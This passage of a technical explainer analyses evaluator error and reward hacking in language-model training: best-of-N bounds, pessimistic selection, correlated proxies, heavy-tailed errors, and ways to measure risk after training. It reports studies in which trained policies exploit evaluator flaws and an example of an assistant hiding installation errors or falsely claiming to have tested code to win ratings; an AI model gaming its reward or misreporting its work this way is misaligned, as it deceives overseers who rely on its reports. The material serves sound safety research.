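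With R/β = 3, this ratio is 20, and the limit on harmful replies in the running example would be 7%. With R/β = 5, the ratio is 148 and the limit is 45%. At R/β = 5.8, the limit reaches 100% and no longer rules anything out. The formula also does not strictly apply if training stops before it finds the best policy or misses it altogether.

A developer can instead estimate C from the trained policy's own replies, by calculating each reply's probability under both models and averaging the ratios. But a few replies with very large ratios may account for most of the average, and a sample can easily miss them. Small changes multiply over a long reply, so if each of 100 word fragments becomes 5% more likely, the whole reply becomes 131 times more likely. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, consider a uniform limit on these ratios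 unrealistic for good policies in open-ended tasks, partly because language models now write long replies.

### How much regret best-of-N allows

There is also a good reason to draw many replies, since a larger pool is more likely to contain an excellent one. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on regret that includes both effects. They compare best-of-N with any policy that the developer would like to match. Let C* be that policy's coverage coefficient, ε the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's replies to a given prompt, and R the range of scores. If N is large enough compared with C*, then

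regret ≤ constant × (R × C* × ln(R/ε)/N + √N × ε).

The first term shrinks as N grows, because the draws become more likely to include a reply as good as the target policy's. The second term grows with N and comes from the change-of-distribution inequality, where the coverage coefficient is at most N.

The second term is very large at ordinary values. With scores from 0 to 1, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 and N = 100, it is √100 × 0.1 = 1, the whole range of scores. The theorem does not specify its constant, but the lemma behind it gives this term a constant of 1, so the bound is vacuous. To reduce the term to 0.1 at the same N, the developer would need a root-mean-square error of 0.01, which means a mean squared error 100 times smaller.

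The best N balances the two terms, which makes the regret proportional to ε^(2/3) if we ignore logarithms and the other quantities. Huang and colleagues show that a better analysis could not remove either problem, because the regret of best-of-N grows like √N × ε in some cases, and for every N there is a case where it is at least of the order of ε^(2/3).

They also prove a limit that applies to every method of choosing a reply with the same information. For any method and any C* from 16 up to the largest possible value, there is a case where

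regret ≥ ¼ × √C* × ε.

With ε = 0.1, this is 0.1 for C* = 16 and 0.25 for C* = 100. The proof considers a reward model that gives every reply the same score. A method that moves far from the reference policy could end up with a lower true score than the reference policy, while one that stays close could miss a better policy further away. The reward model's scores are the same in both cases, so extra computation cannot determine which case applies.

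For small errors, best-of-N can fall well short of this limit. When ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times as large. The difference mostly disappears if the target policy makes each reply at most a moderate number of times as likely as the reference policy does, and best-of-N is then close to optimal with a well-chosen N. This condition often holds when answers are either right or wrong and the reference policy is right reasonably often.

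### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues propose a method that can reach the general limit, up to a constant. It is pessimistic in the sense that it trusts high scores less when they would take the policy far from the reference policy. It aims for the policy that maximises

average evaluator score − β × (C − 1)/2,

where C is the policy's own coverage coefficient and β sets the strength of the penalty. The quantity C − 1 is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies (some definitions, including theirs, halve it). The method works as follows:

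1. Draw N replies from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find a cutoff λ such that the weights max(0, (score − λ)/β) average 1 across the N replies.
3. Draw another N replies and consider them one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted.
4. If none is accepted, return one more random draw from the reference policy.

For example, suppose the reference policy has four equally likely replies with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and β is 0.2. If the first step draws each reply equally often, the cutoff is 0.33 and the weights are 0, 0.33, 1.33 and 2.33. The reply scoring 0.8 then makes up 58% of accepted replies, the one scoring 0.6 makes up 33%, the one scoring 0.4 makes up 8%, and the one scoring 0.2 never appears. Best-of-N with a large N would almost always return the reply scoring 0.8.

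*Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes this as a linear reweighting of the reference policy. No weight can exceed 1 + R/β, so with R/β = 10 a reply can become at most 11 times as likely. The standard penalty in RLHF would allow a factor of about 22,000 at the same setting. With scores from 0 to 1 and β = 0.2, the limit is 6. The ideal pessimistic policy would therefore limit false passes in the running example to 1.8% and harmful replies to 2.8%, assuming it also passed the safety test. Unlike with best-of-N, drawing more replies would not weaken this limit.

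For regret, Huang and colleagues prove that if N is at least about R/β times a logarithmic factor,

regret ≤ constant × (√C* × ε + β × C* + ε²/β).

Setting β to ε/√C* makes all three terms equal to √C* × ε, which matches the general limit apart from the constant. Even an optimal guarantee can be useless, however, if the bound exceeds the top of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.1, C* = 16 and a constant of 1, each term is 0.4 and the bound is 1.2. With ε = 0.01, the bound would be 0.12.

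### The GSM8K experiment

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on several tasks, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems where the true score is whether the final answer is right. They generated about 20,000 replies to each problem and repeatedly drew smaller pools from them. Four reward models, listed here from smallest to largest, scored the replies. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy relative to a single reply from the language model, with N = 8,192.

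| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | Phi-3-Mini, pessimistic | Mistral-7B, best-of-N | Mistral-7B, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM | +13.1% | +12.4% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With the weakest reward model, OASST, best-of-N accuracy rose at first, then fell as N grew, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. By N = 8,192, both language models were less accurate than if they had answered once. Pessimistic selection avoided this decline. With the strongest reward model, however, its caution reduced accuracy, especially for Mistral-7B.

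The comparison somewhat favours pessimism, because the table shows pessimism's results with the best β for each case, while best-of-N used a fixed N. Huang and colleagues found that best-of-N performed about as well when they also chose N carefully. They attribute this to the answers being either right or wrong, a setting where their theory predicts that best-of-N is close to optimal.

### What a developer needs to know to tune it

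The best β depends on ε and C*, and a developer knows neither. Developers can use labels to estimate the average ε across prompts, but the theorem uses its value for each prompt. C* describes a good policy that the developer doesn't yet have. Suppose C* is 16 and the developer sets β believing that ε is 0.01, when it is 0.03. With the constant again set to 1, the developer would expect a bound of 0.12, but the actual bound would be 0.52. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these quantities may be unknown. They reply that best-of-N cannot be sure of reaching the general limit even when a developer knows both. They add that their method's accuracy was fairly stable as N grew, so in practice only β needs tuning.

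Developers usually tune either method with true labels. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the average true score of best-of-N changes direction at most once as N grows. A developer who sees the score peak can therefore stop at that N. The paper's tuning method, HedgeTune, finds this point, but it needs true scores as well as the evaluator's.

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, estimate the evaluator's uncertainty without more labels. They trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models scored the same correct answer about who created Superman very differently. Their method restricts changes to the policy more where the models disagree. They prove that this makes the policy less likely to be worse than the reference policy, assuming that the reward model's errors are independent, normally distributed and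 zero on average. An exploit that all ten models overrate would violate this assumption, and the method would restrict it less because the models agree.

Sriraman and Block question whether pessimism is necessary for ordinary quality improvements. They measure performance by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen reply beats one from the reference policy, and the evaluator's error by how often it misorders two replies from that policy. By these measures, best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor if N is well chosen, and the chi-squared method can do much worse than a simpler rule. That rule picks at random from the top 1/M of the draws, so no reply becomes more than M times as likely, however many replies the system draws. In the running case, with M = 25, the system could draw 1,000 replies and pick from the top 40 while keeping the limit of 8.5%.

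The result is less reassuring about safety. Like ranking accuracy, win rate doesn't measure how bad a bad reply is, so a system can have an excellent win rate and still cause rare but serious harm. The error term in the bound for best-of-N also grows in proportion to N. If an evaluator misorders a fifth of pairs, the term exceeds 1 at N = 5 unless the unspecified constant is small.

Pessimism does not remove the mistakes the evaluator already makes on the reference policy's replies. In Wachi and colleagues' experiment with Skywork, a pessimistic version returned unsafe replies 8.7% of the time at N = 256, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N. Stronger selection was safer here because Skywork tended to rank safe replies higher.

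### Labelling the final policy's replies

The simplest remedy is to measure the error again after optimisation. The developer freezes the assistant, including its value of N and its reward model, draws 1,000 fresh replies to randomly chosen user prompts, and has people label them. If the sample contains no false passes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on false passes as a share of the assistant's own replies. The limit on harmful replies is then again 1% + 0.3% = 1.3%, with the same joint confidence of 90%.

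Labelling a sample of the deployed policy's replies needs no coverage coefficient, because the sample comes from the policy that users will interact with. It works equally well for best-of-N and reinforcement learning, and it takes far fewer labels than labelling more of the reference policy's replies. Lowering the bound from 7.5% to 0.3% with the reference policy would take about 25,000 labels with no false passes.

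The new labels make the evaluator less important. If none of the 1,000 replies is harmful, the labels alone put an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of harmful replies. The evaluator helps if some are harmful. With ten harmful replies, all flagged, the labels alone give a limit of 1.7%, compared with 1.3% when the developer combines them with the safety test.

The new sample may also contain false passes, and a developer who finds them will probably want to retrain and test again. Repeating this until a sample has none weakens the guarantee. If five successive assistants each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 23%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the developer could allow 1% for each of five tests, which raises the limit on false passes from a sample of 1,000 with none to 0.46%. Each test also needs new replies and labels, because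 an assistant trained on the old ones may have learned to avoid only those mistakes.

The measurement stops applying when the policy changes. McKinney, Duan and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that reward models that worked for the policy trained alongside them could fail when reused to train a new one. Even without retraining, replacing Skywork with Beaver in the experiment by Wachi and colleagues would have roughly doubled the share of unsafe replies at N = 256. If an assistant keeps learning from its users, its developer would have to keep sampling.

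For some changes, the developer can apply the correction to the new measurement instead of starting again. If N rises from 25 to 100, the new assistant in effect picks the best of four best-of-25 replies. No reply is more than four times as likely as it was from the assistant the developer tested, so at most 1.2% of replies are false passes. If the new assistant passes its own safety test, at most 2.2% of its replies are harmful.

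The measurement can also become invalid if the prompts change or if the assistant behaves differently when people are testing it. A user who asks the same question 25 times and keeps the reply that best serves a harmful purpose is running best-of-25 on the tested assistant. Even if that user's prompts are typical, the limit on false passes among the replies they keep is again 7.5%.

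## Checking whether the errors fall where the exploits are

Labelling the final policy's replies measures the evaluator's error only after training. It would help to know beforehand how fast the error will grow. The error rate on the reference policy's replies is not enough to predict this, because two evaluators with the same rate can have errors that grow at very different speeds under optimisation.

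Suppose half of the reference policy's harmful replies in the running case are abusive and the other half give dangerous medical advice. One evaluator misses each harmful reply with 50% probability, whatever its content. Another flags all the abuse and misses all the medical advice. Both have a miss rate q of 50% on these replies. Training against the first evaluator makes both kinds of harm rarer, because each still scores lower on average than a harmless reply. If q stays at 50%, at most 2% of the assistant's replies are harmful. Training against the second evaluator removes only the abuse. That evaluator then misses every remaining harmful reply, so q rises to 100% and the safety test puts no limit on harm.

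### Random errors and exploitable errors

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers that developers use to train language models on mathematics, programming and similar tasks. It calls an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on something else about the answer, such as its format. A systematic false pass, in which the checker accepts a wrong answer, is exploitable if the model being trained can produce the triggering feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

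Random errors weaken the training signal without changing its direction. If a checker accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones, right answers earn 1 − b on average and wrong answers earn a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b,

which is also the denominator in the correction by Lee and colleagues. In theory, learning slows as J shrinks, stops when J is zero and reverses when J is negative. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves J at 0.2. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so J does not determine the result by itself.

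Exploitable errors can be much more damaging. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, also cited in the survey, training with a correct checker gave 85.6% accuracy. When the checker wrongly accepted answers containing a trigger word, "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When the trigger was instead opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger earned and how often the initial policy produced it.

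The same thing happens with flaws that nobody planted. One language-model judge tended to approve replies that began with a stock phrase, and after a policy was trained against it, 94% of the policy's outputs were "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty replies.

Random evaluator errors do more harm in best-of-N sampling than in reinforcement learning. Best-of-N can select any single reply that the evaluator wrongly approved, while a policy in training has to learn a pattern, which random errors lack.

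### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that takes account of where the errors fall. The evaluator's score is an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true score over the states and actions that a reference policy visits, with later visits given less weight. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true score than the reference policy.

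Requiring a positive correlation excludes scores that were never a sensible guide, such as the true score with its sign reversed. The definition still lets the two scores differ by any amount in situations the reference policy never visits, which a limit on worst-case error would not allow. Optimisation is most likely to find exploits in those situations.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in several simulated environments and in RLHF:

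- In traffic control, a few self-driving cars try to shorten everyone's commute, and the proxy rewards average speed. The optimised cars blocked a motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved fast while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.
- In pandemic control, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- In glucose control, the policy gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
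- In RLHF, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true score.

In every case, the proxy correlated with the true score under the reference policy, and optimising the proxy without restraint made the true score much worse. The table gives median true scores over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy with no penalty | With a KL penalty on actions | With a chi-squared penalty on states and actions |
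|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The KL penalty, standard in RLHF, measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' actions. In the glucose setting, it failed because giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the actions but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The chi-squared penalty also accounts for the states the policy reaches, so it discourages this drift. In RLHF, where each reply is a single action, the two penalties differ only in how they measure distance, and they gave similar results.

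These results show what a penalty can achieve when it is well tuned. Laidlaw and colleagues report each result at the penalty strength that gave the best true score, and a developer could not identify that strength without observing the true score.

### The bound from correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst true score that is consistent with a given correlation. Let G be the gain in the evaluator's score over the reference policy, and let D be the chi-squared divergence, which is the coverage coefficient minus 1. Measure both scores in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

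true improvement ≥ r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²).

The bound comes from splitting the true score into r times the evaluator's score plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder uncorrelated with it. The first part improves by r × G. The remainder could get worse, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average can change by at most √D. Raising the evaluator's score by G accounts for some of the policy's movement, which lowers that limit to √(D − G²).

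Two cases with r = 0.9 show how the terms compare:

- With G = 2 and D = 9, the bound is 0.9 × 2 − 0.436 × √5 = 1.80 − 0.97, or about +0.8.
- With G = 3 and D = 99, it is 0.9 × 3 − 0.436 × √90 = 2.70 − 4.14, or about −1.4.

The evaluator gives the second policy the higher score, but the policy might be 1.4 standard deviations worse than the reference policy by the true score. An earlier bound by Laidlaw and colleagues gives slightly weaker results, +0.77 and −1.49.

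The bound is above zero only if 1 − r² is less than G²/D. This requires a correlation above 0.75 for the first policy and above 0.95 for the second. Many evaluators fall well short of both. Landesberg measured a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 between a judge's scores and the reference scores. At that correlation, the bound for the first policy would allow the true score to fall by up to 1.6 standard deviations.

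D can be large even when typical behaviour barely changes. If a policy acts like the reference policy 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time does something the reference policy does once in a million times, D is about 100. The correlation r would not reveal this, because the rare behaviour changes r by less than 0.0001 even if it is 10 standard deviations worse than average and the evaluator scores it 3 standard deviations above average.

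The theorem does not apply to behaviour that the reference policy never shows. D is infinite there, and no data from the reference policy constrain the true score, which could be arbitrarily bad. The motorway example comes close to this case, since human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp.

A developer also has to estimate r and D. Estimating r requires true scores for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues estimate D with a discriminator, a neural network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The calculated guarantee then depends on the accuracy of this second learned model, and will be too optimistic if the discriminator underestimates D.

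### Light and heavy tails

The standard KL penalty averages the logarithm of how much likelier each reply has become, whereas chi-squared averages the ratio itself. A reply that becomes a million times likelier counts as only about 14 in the KL average each time the policy produces it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether this mild penalty is enough depends on how often the evaluator makes extreme errors.

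A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. Suppose a policy matches the reference policy, except that it replaces a fraction 1/t of its replies with ones that score above t. This raises the average score by about 1 or more, whatever t is. The table compares the penalty for this change under a heavy tail, where the reference policy's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and under a light tail, where that probability is e^(−t).

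| t | Replies moved | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail | Chi-squared cost, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 1.00 | 1,000,000 |

With the heavy tail, the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy falls towards zero as t rises. A policy can therefore raise its average score by any amount, with almost no divergence, by producing a few replies with enormous scores. If those scores are errors, the policy is no better than the reference policy, an outcome that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) The policy could even be less safe than the reference policy, because those few replies may be harmful.

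If the error has a light tail, gaining extra score always incurs a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is also independent of the true score, and the true score has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true score rise without limit. Extreme scores then come partly from replies that really are excellent.

Independence is a strong condition, but requiring only that the errors be unbiased is not enough. In the paper's counterexample, the true score follows a standard normal distribution. The evaluator makes large but unbiased errors on replies with true scores between −1 and 1, and none on the rest. Almost every reply above a very high threshold is a mediocre one that the evaluator overrated. As the threshold rises, the true scores of the selected replies approach 1 (the paper gives the limit as 0), although much better replies exist.

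Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha, to find out which kind of tail real evaluators have. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments with both models, and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random text, which were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that Starling scored very highly. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would raise its average score by only 0.026, a small gain for a KL divergence of 13.35.

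These measurements are only partly reassuring, because they concern the reward model's scores, and a light tail in the scores suggests but does not prove a light tail in the errors. Earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues also found that the true score eventually falls as optimisation continues, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked so far.

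Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report later measurements in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They found that open reward models still often looked light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they deliberately made the tail of a small reward model heavier by raising the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of replies but makes extreme scores count for much more. They used a stronger reward model's score in place of the true score. With a KL penalty, this score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference policy. With Rényi penalties, a family that includes the logarithm of the coverage coefficient, it usually rose and then levelled off.

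Changing the penalty therefore helped in the case where theory predicts that KL will fail. Ranking accuracy was the same before and after the transformation, so the experiment also shows that ranking accuracy cannot reveal this risk. But Zhang and colleagues' theorem for Rényi penalties limits how far the evaluator's score can rise and puts no limit on the fall in the true score.

Limiting scores to a fixed range also rules out heavy tails. It does not prevent reward hacking, since an exploit can still receive the maximum score. It can also distort the goal when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system that would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

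### Errors that do little harm

Not every error is an opportunity for the policy. The theorem by Shang and colleagues on errors in rare replies, mentioned earlier, shows how rare those replies must be. Suppose an evaluator is right about every reply outside some set Z. Compare a policy trained on its scores with one trained on the true scores from the same starting point. Up to training time T, the probabilities that the two policies give to any group of replies differ by at most ε if

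initial probability of Z ≤ 2ε / (Δ × e^(10B²T)).

Here Δ is the largest error on Z, and B is the size of the largest set of features the policy uses to represent a reply. T is roughly the number of training steps times the learning rate. The result holds because a reply's influence on each update is proportional to its current probability, so errors on very rare replies hardly affect the direction of training.

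The condition becomes demanding very quickly. Let scores run from −1 to 1, so that Δ is at most 2, and set ε to 1% and B to 1. The erroneous replies must then start with a combined probability below

- 1 in 15,000 for T = 0.5;
- 1 in 2.2 million for T = 1;
- 1 in 49 billion for T = 2.

In the running case, the 1,000 matching labels limit the evaluator's errors to 0.3% of the reference policy's replies. This bound satisfies the condition only up to T = 0.12. For T = 1, the developer would need about 6.6 million labels without an error.

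These figures illustrate the formula and do not predict a real assistant's behavior. The theorem covers a simple kind of policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. Its condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a rare exploit may stay rare for much longer. Still, some time limit fits the experiments Gupta and Joshi reviewed. On a logical reasoning task, for instance, the checker's score and the true score began to diverge only after about 250 steps.

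Shang and colleagues also simulated the helpful kind of error, in which the evaluator underrates a mediocre reply. The policy chose between an excellent reply with a true score of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8, and several bad ones with −1. If the mediocre reply was much more common at the start, training on the true scores stalled on it. When the evaluator wrongly gave it −1, training went straight to the excellent one. They proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the excellent reply is rare enough at the start.

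They found a related effect when they trained a small Qwen model to satisfy two constraints in each reply, such as starting with a verb. Only replies that satisfied both counted as correct. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could teach the model only the easier one, while rewarding only replies that satisfied both could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both methods tended to work.

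Beneficial errors mainly affect how quickly a policy improves. An evaluator can make many of them and still pass one common kind of harmful reply, so a developer cannot treat them as offsetting the evaluator's false passes.

### Shared blind spots

A second evaluator can catch the first one's mistakes only if it makes different ones. Two evaluators that each miss 10% of harmful replies will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same replies.

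Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. For two closely related Llama models, the figure was 97% on data from the HELM benchmark. It was 99.9% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, which had no publicly stated connection. Pairs of more accurate models had more correlated errors. A developer who replaces a weak evaluator with a strong one may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder for other strong models to catch.

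Taking a majority vote does not solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Two models making independent errors among three equally tempting wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often went against it. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. An average correlation of about 0.44 between the judges' errors would produce this result.

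An evaluator built from the same base model as the assistant could share its misconceptions. The assistant would then write some harmful replies because it mistakes them for good advice, and the evaluator would pass them for the same reason. This can happen without any optimisation against the evaluator. A more capable assistant may also make mistakes that are harder to recognise. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

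People have blind spots too, especially when they cannot see everything a system did. In one example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), an assistant installs software and a person judges the result from a log. If an installation fails, the assistant can earn a better rating by hiding the error messages. Lang and colleagues prove that when people judge from partial observations, RLHF can favour policies that make their performance look better than it is, or that spend too much effort on making a good impression.

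A reward model trained on those ratings would learn the same mistake, and its scores would agree perfectly with new ratings from people who see the same log. The 1% allowance for label errors in the running case, which came from experts re-examining replies, therefore covers only harm that the experts could see. If the assistant reports that it has tested some code when it hasn't, an expert who reads only the report may be no better able to tell than the original annotator. The developer would have to give the experts more information, such as a record of the commands the assistant ran.

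### Searching for exploits

Random samples often miss rare exploits, so developers also search for them. In an adversarial search, a person or a program tries to produce bad outputs that the evaluator passes, and learns from each failed attempt. Gupta and Joshi used this kind of search to look for incorrect program fixes that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. A single attempt succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks, and repeated attempts on 28.5%.

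A successful search proves that the worst-case error is large and gives the developer a specific flaw to repair. An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence that the error is small, because a stronger search might succeed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this about their own search, which could cover only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

A search can also overstate the risk in training, since it may find outputs the policy would never produce. For example, one search made judges accept wrong answers more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 judge-dataset combinations. With more realistic additions to the answers, the rates were 27.5% to 58% for Llama-based judges and at most 23% for Qwen- and Gemma-based ones. To learn which flaws a policy is likely to exploit, the developer can run a trial of the actual training method and have people inspect the replies whose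 scores rose most.

The developer also needs to know whether these tests can detect reward hacking when it occurs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that gives a judge known biases, then trains a policy against that judge. Since the experimenter knows where the judge's errors are, a failure to detect them shows a weakness in the test.

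### How much of the gain an unused panel confirms

Another test uses evaluators that played no part in training. Wan and colleagues recommend scoring the policy before and after training with both the training evaluator and a panel of unused ones, then calculating

share of the gain confirmed = gain according to the panel / gain according to the training evaluator.

If the training evaluator's score rises by 0.30 and the panel's by 0.12, the panel confirms 40% of the gain. A negative ratio means the panel scored the policy lower than before. Wan and colleagues advise reporting both gains as well as the ratio, because the ratio becomes unstable when the training evaluator's gain is small. They found no such measurement for robots, although the necessary simulators exist.

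In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on language models. They trained a Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions, using a rubric for each question that listed what a good answer should contain. During training, either a weak evaluator (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) decided which criteria each answer met. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited criteria that a panel of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) unanimously rejected.

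| Training evaluator | Subject | Share of new credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Before training, the weak evaluator agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria, and only 10% of its verdicts were false passes. By the end, the whole panel rejected 65% of the new credits, up from 39%. These shares aren't directly comparable with the 10%, which is a share of all verdicts, but the rise shows that false passes made up a growing share of what the policy was learning. Larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

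An external medical benchmark supported the panel's judgement. The policy trained with the weak evaluator scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong evaluator was still improving at the end of training.

Even so, a panel can miss errors that it shares with the training evaluator. In this experiment, both used the same rubrics, which mostly rewarded including particular content. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked judges to compare answers without a rubric, the judges preferred the original model to the one trained with the strong evaluator. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A developer should therefore choose a panel that differs from the training evaluator in criteria, information and base model, and should have people check some of its verdicts.

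A test that takes less work is to reword the policy's replies and score them again with the same evaluator. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that did this with a process reward model, which scores the steps of an argument. Rewording the trained policy's replies removed 43% of the gain in score. Since rewording should preserve the reasoning, much of that gain must have come from style.

### Why calibration lapses after retraining

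Developers of robot systems often use conformal prediction to attach a margin of error to an evaluator's score. They run the evaluator on a held-out set of attempts with known outcomes, record the size of each error, and use the 95th percentile as the margin. If the margin is 0.08, a score of 0.70 becomes an interval from 0.62 to 0.78, and about 95% of such intervals will contain the true value. The method works for any evaluator, but a poor one will have a wide margin.

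The guarantee requires later attempts to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, which means that they come from the same distribution and that their order carries no information about the errors. Wan and colleagues explain that training a policy against the evaluator breaks this condition because it shifts the robot's behaviour toward attempts that the evaluator overrates. Selecting attempts by their scores also breaks it, even if the policy stays the same.

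The change-of-distribution inequality limits how many intervals can miss the true value. If no attempt becomes more than B times as likely, the share that miss can rise from 5% to at most B × 5%. With B = 4, up to 20% could miss, and with B = 20, all of them could, so the margin guarantees nothing.

The developer can restore the guarantee by freezing the retrained policy and calibrating again on its new attempts, but this requires new labels after every update. Some methods recalibrate continuously as outcomes arrive, but they guarantee the stated coverage only in the long run. A robot could therefore have many more errors than the margin allows just after an update, when its behaviour has changed and few new outcomes are available.

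## Adding up the risk over many decisions

The limits so far describe a share of replies, such as the 1.3% that may be harmful after the developer has labelled the final assistant's output. For serious harms, the developer may need to know the chance that even one reply is harmful. A deployed assistant writes so many replies that a small error rate per reply can make an error almost certain over a day's use.

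### From one decision to a million

Suppose the evaluator wrongly passes a harmful output with probability p at each decision. The union bound says that the chance of at least one error in n decisions is at most the sum of the separate chances, or np. If the errors are independent, the formula for best-of-N draws applies again, and the chance is exactly

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the false-pass rate is 0.3%, the limit that 1,000 clean labels support, the chance of at least one false pass in 1,000 decisions is 95%. The union bound on that chance is 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1, but 3 is the expected number of false passes.

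| Decisions | Chance of at least one false pass at 0.3% each | Rate that keeps the total below 1% | Clean labels needed to show that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 26% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

The last column comes from the rule of three. At one minute per label, 300 million labels would take one person about 2,500 years of full-time work, and a single false pass among them would require more labels.

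The 95% figure assumes that the evaluator's errors are independent, which the union bound does not require. If the 1,000 decisions came in 100 groups of ten, and the evaluator was always right or wrong about a whole group, the chance of any false pass would fall to 26%. The expected number of false passes would still be three, because errors would occur less often but ten at a time.

Both formulas require p to describe the decisions as they actually occur, including any effect of earlier ones. Lu's *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves a union bound for a system that repeatedly proposes a new version of itself and tests it. The bound holds if, given everything that has happened before, each test's chance of accepting a bad version stays below that test's limit. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), proves that under the same kind of condition,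 1 − (1 − p)^n is an upper limit on the chance of failure even if the decisions are not independent.

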